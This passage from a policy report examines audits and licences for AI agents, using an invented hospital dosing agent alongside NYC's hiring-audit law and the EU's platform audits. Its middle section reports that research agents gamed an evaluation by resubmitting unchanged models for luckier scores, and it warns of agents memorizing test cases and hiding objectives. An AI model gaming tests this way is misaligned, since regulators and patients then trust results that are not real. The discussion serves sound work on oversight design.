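The method also needs a test to aim at, so it can't repair faults that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated programme working on such faults could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a model that is still misaligned.

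The most useful result for a regulator may be that when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Suppose the auditor gives the start-up all 78,000 test drafts with the 16 failures marked, the start-up trains the agent on them, and the agent then passes every one. That retest can't show whether the agent learned to read kidney results or only memorized those patients' cases.

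Keeping some cases secret solves only part of this problem. Chen and colleagues used their unseen test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. They acknowledged that this made the test part of the selection process, so they used Petri, the automated audit tool, for the final test. If the start-up offered eight repairs and the auditor picked the one that did best on the secret cases, those cases would also lose some of their value as a test. The auditor needs separate sets of cases for making the repair, choosing between repairs and reaching the verdict.

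The agents also cheated sometimes. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, 26 of which involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. A company under a deadline has the same temptation. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing each retest and the company can retest it ten times, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A mandate should require companies to describe what changed before each retest, and the report should list every attempt.

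### A licence that software can read

An agent's permissions may change from day to day while it is on probation, so somebody has to keep track of them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. Each certificate would cover one system in one place for one purpose, so an agent licensed for adult wards might not be licensed for children's wards.

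An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. In the standard version, every score must reach a threshold set by the regulator, so high accuracy can't make up for a broken stop button. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's margin of error must reach the threshold. If the threshold was 90 and the invented agent scored 92 for control, with a margin from 86 to 97, it would be denied. The outcomes are approval, approval with conditions and denial. Certificates expire, and the issuer can suspend or revoke them after an incident or an unapproved change.

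Approval with conditions is the most useful part. The hospital's ordering software could check the certificate every morning and reject the agent's drafts for any patients the certificate excludes, such as those with kidney failure. The restriction would then apply even if nobody on the ward had read the regulator's letter.

The scoring is much weaker. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, then requires the risk score to be at least as high as the threshold. Taken literally, that would license dangerous systems and refuse safe ones. A later passage describes a risk score "degrading" below its threshold, so 100 presumably means safest, but the definition needs rewriting before a regulator could use it. More seriously, the proposal relies on "standardised test suites" without saying what they are. An alignment score of 84 would look as reliable as a control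 score of 84, although the hospital can test control with stop drills and nobody has an adequate test for hidden objectives.

Saparning also overstates what cryptography can do. The certificate refers to a hash of the audit file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file later, the code no longer matches. This exposes altered audits, but not fake ones, although the proposal claims that it does. If an auditor invents 500 passes and then calculates the code, it will still match the file.

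The remedy Saparning suggests for companies that train their systems to pass the tests, raising the thresholds, is no better. An agent that has learned the test will clear a threshold of 95 as easily as one of 80, so regulators would achieve more by using new test cases.

Automatic suspension is the riskiest feature of the proposal. A system whose score falls too low immediately loses its authorisation, and its operator may lose insurance cover. In the hospital, a false alarm could cause this at three in the morning. It would be safer for a falling score to trigger a restriction and a call to someone with the authority to suspend the system.

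The proposal has one author and reports no trial. It lists "economic rents" and "regulatory lock-in" among the advantages of controlling such a scheme, which is a good reason for a public body to run it.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Some places have required outside audits of algorithms for long enough to show results. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

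The auditor mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish that figure and continue to use the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. It also leaves a lot to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found further problems with the required data, its reliability and the choice of demographic groups. (They work for an audit firm that has developed a compliance tool for this law.)

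Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no public audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may have no covered tool, or it may have used its considerable discretion to decide that its tool isn't covered. By early November 2024, other researchers searching for every public audit had found 116.

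New York City did little to find out which employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's audit covered the law's first two years and that the city has since promised improvements.

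Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

A hospital regulator could find hospitals that have not filed an audit by asking AI suppliers for lists of their customers. If a supplier lists 200 hospitals and only 180 have filed, the regulator can contact the other 20. The regulator should also decide for itself which agents the audit duty covers, and set a limit that triggers a consequence when crossed.

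### The EU's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has better rules for what happens after an audit. It requires annual outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor makes recommendations, and the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If the company rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

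The first of these audits became public in late 2024. Their overall grades are a poor measure of progress, because a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform could fix nine faults out of ten and get the same grade the next year. Readers can learn more by following one obligation through successive audits and comparing the company's promises with the next auditor's findings. Even then, a result may improve only because the auditor used a different test.

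A hospital mandate could copy the one-month reply for minor and major faults, since the hospital may know a better repair than the auditor does. It shouldn't let a hospital offer an explanation instead of fixing a critical fault.

### What it costs, and who can afford it

Published cost estimates differ enormously because they describe different work. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that it would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Estimates from the US Chamber of Commerce and Brundage and colleagues start in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Commission made its estimate before hospitals could buy agents built on general models, so it is probably too low for the invented example.

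Guha and colleagues argue that any AI rule should have a reasonable chance of reducing the harm it targets at a feasible cost. They title their discussion of the tensions in auditing "Effective but Expensive" and ask whether licensing would protect established companies from competition. A fixed levy could likewise favor large deployers over small ones. The $25,000 levy is about a cent per draft for the large hospital, but 63 cents for a rural hospital with 40,000 drafts a year. That might lead the rural hospital to give up the agent, or to use one without telling anyone.

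Charging by the draft would solve the problem with the levy. At 1.25 cents per draft, the rural hospital would pay $500 and the large one $25,000. Charging this way wouldn't reduce the amount of testing, because even the smallest hospital needs about 30,000 error-free drafts to support the dose claim. At 40,000 drafts a year, the rural hospital would need nine months without an error to collect that evidence from its own wards.

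Small hospitals therefore have to share evidence. They could use the same version of the agent with the same instructions and permissions, and the auditor could test that version once with a mix of patients from all of them. Each hospital would then need only a short visit to confirm its settings and fallback and to check how attentive its pharmacists are. A hospital could use its own instructions if it paid for its own tests.
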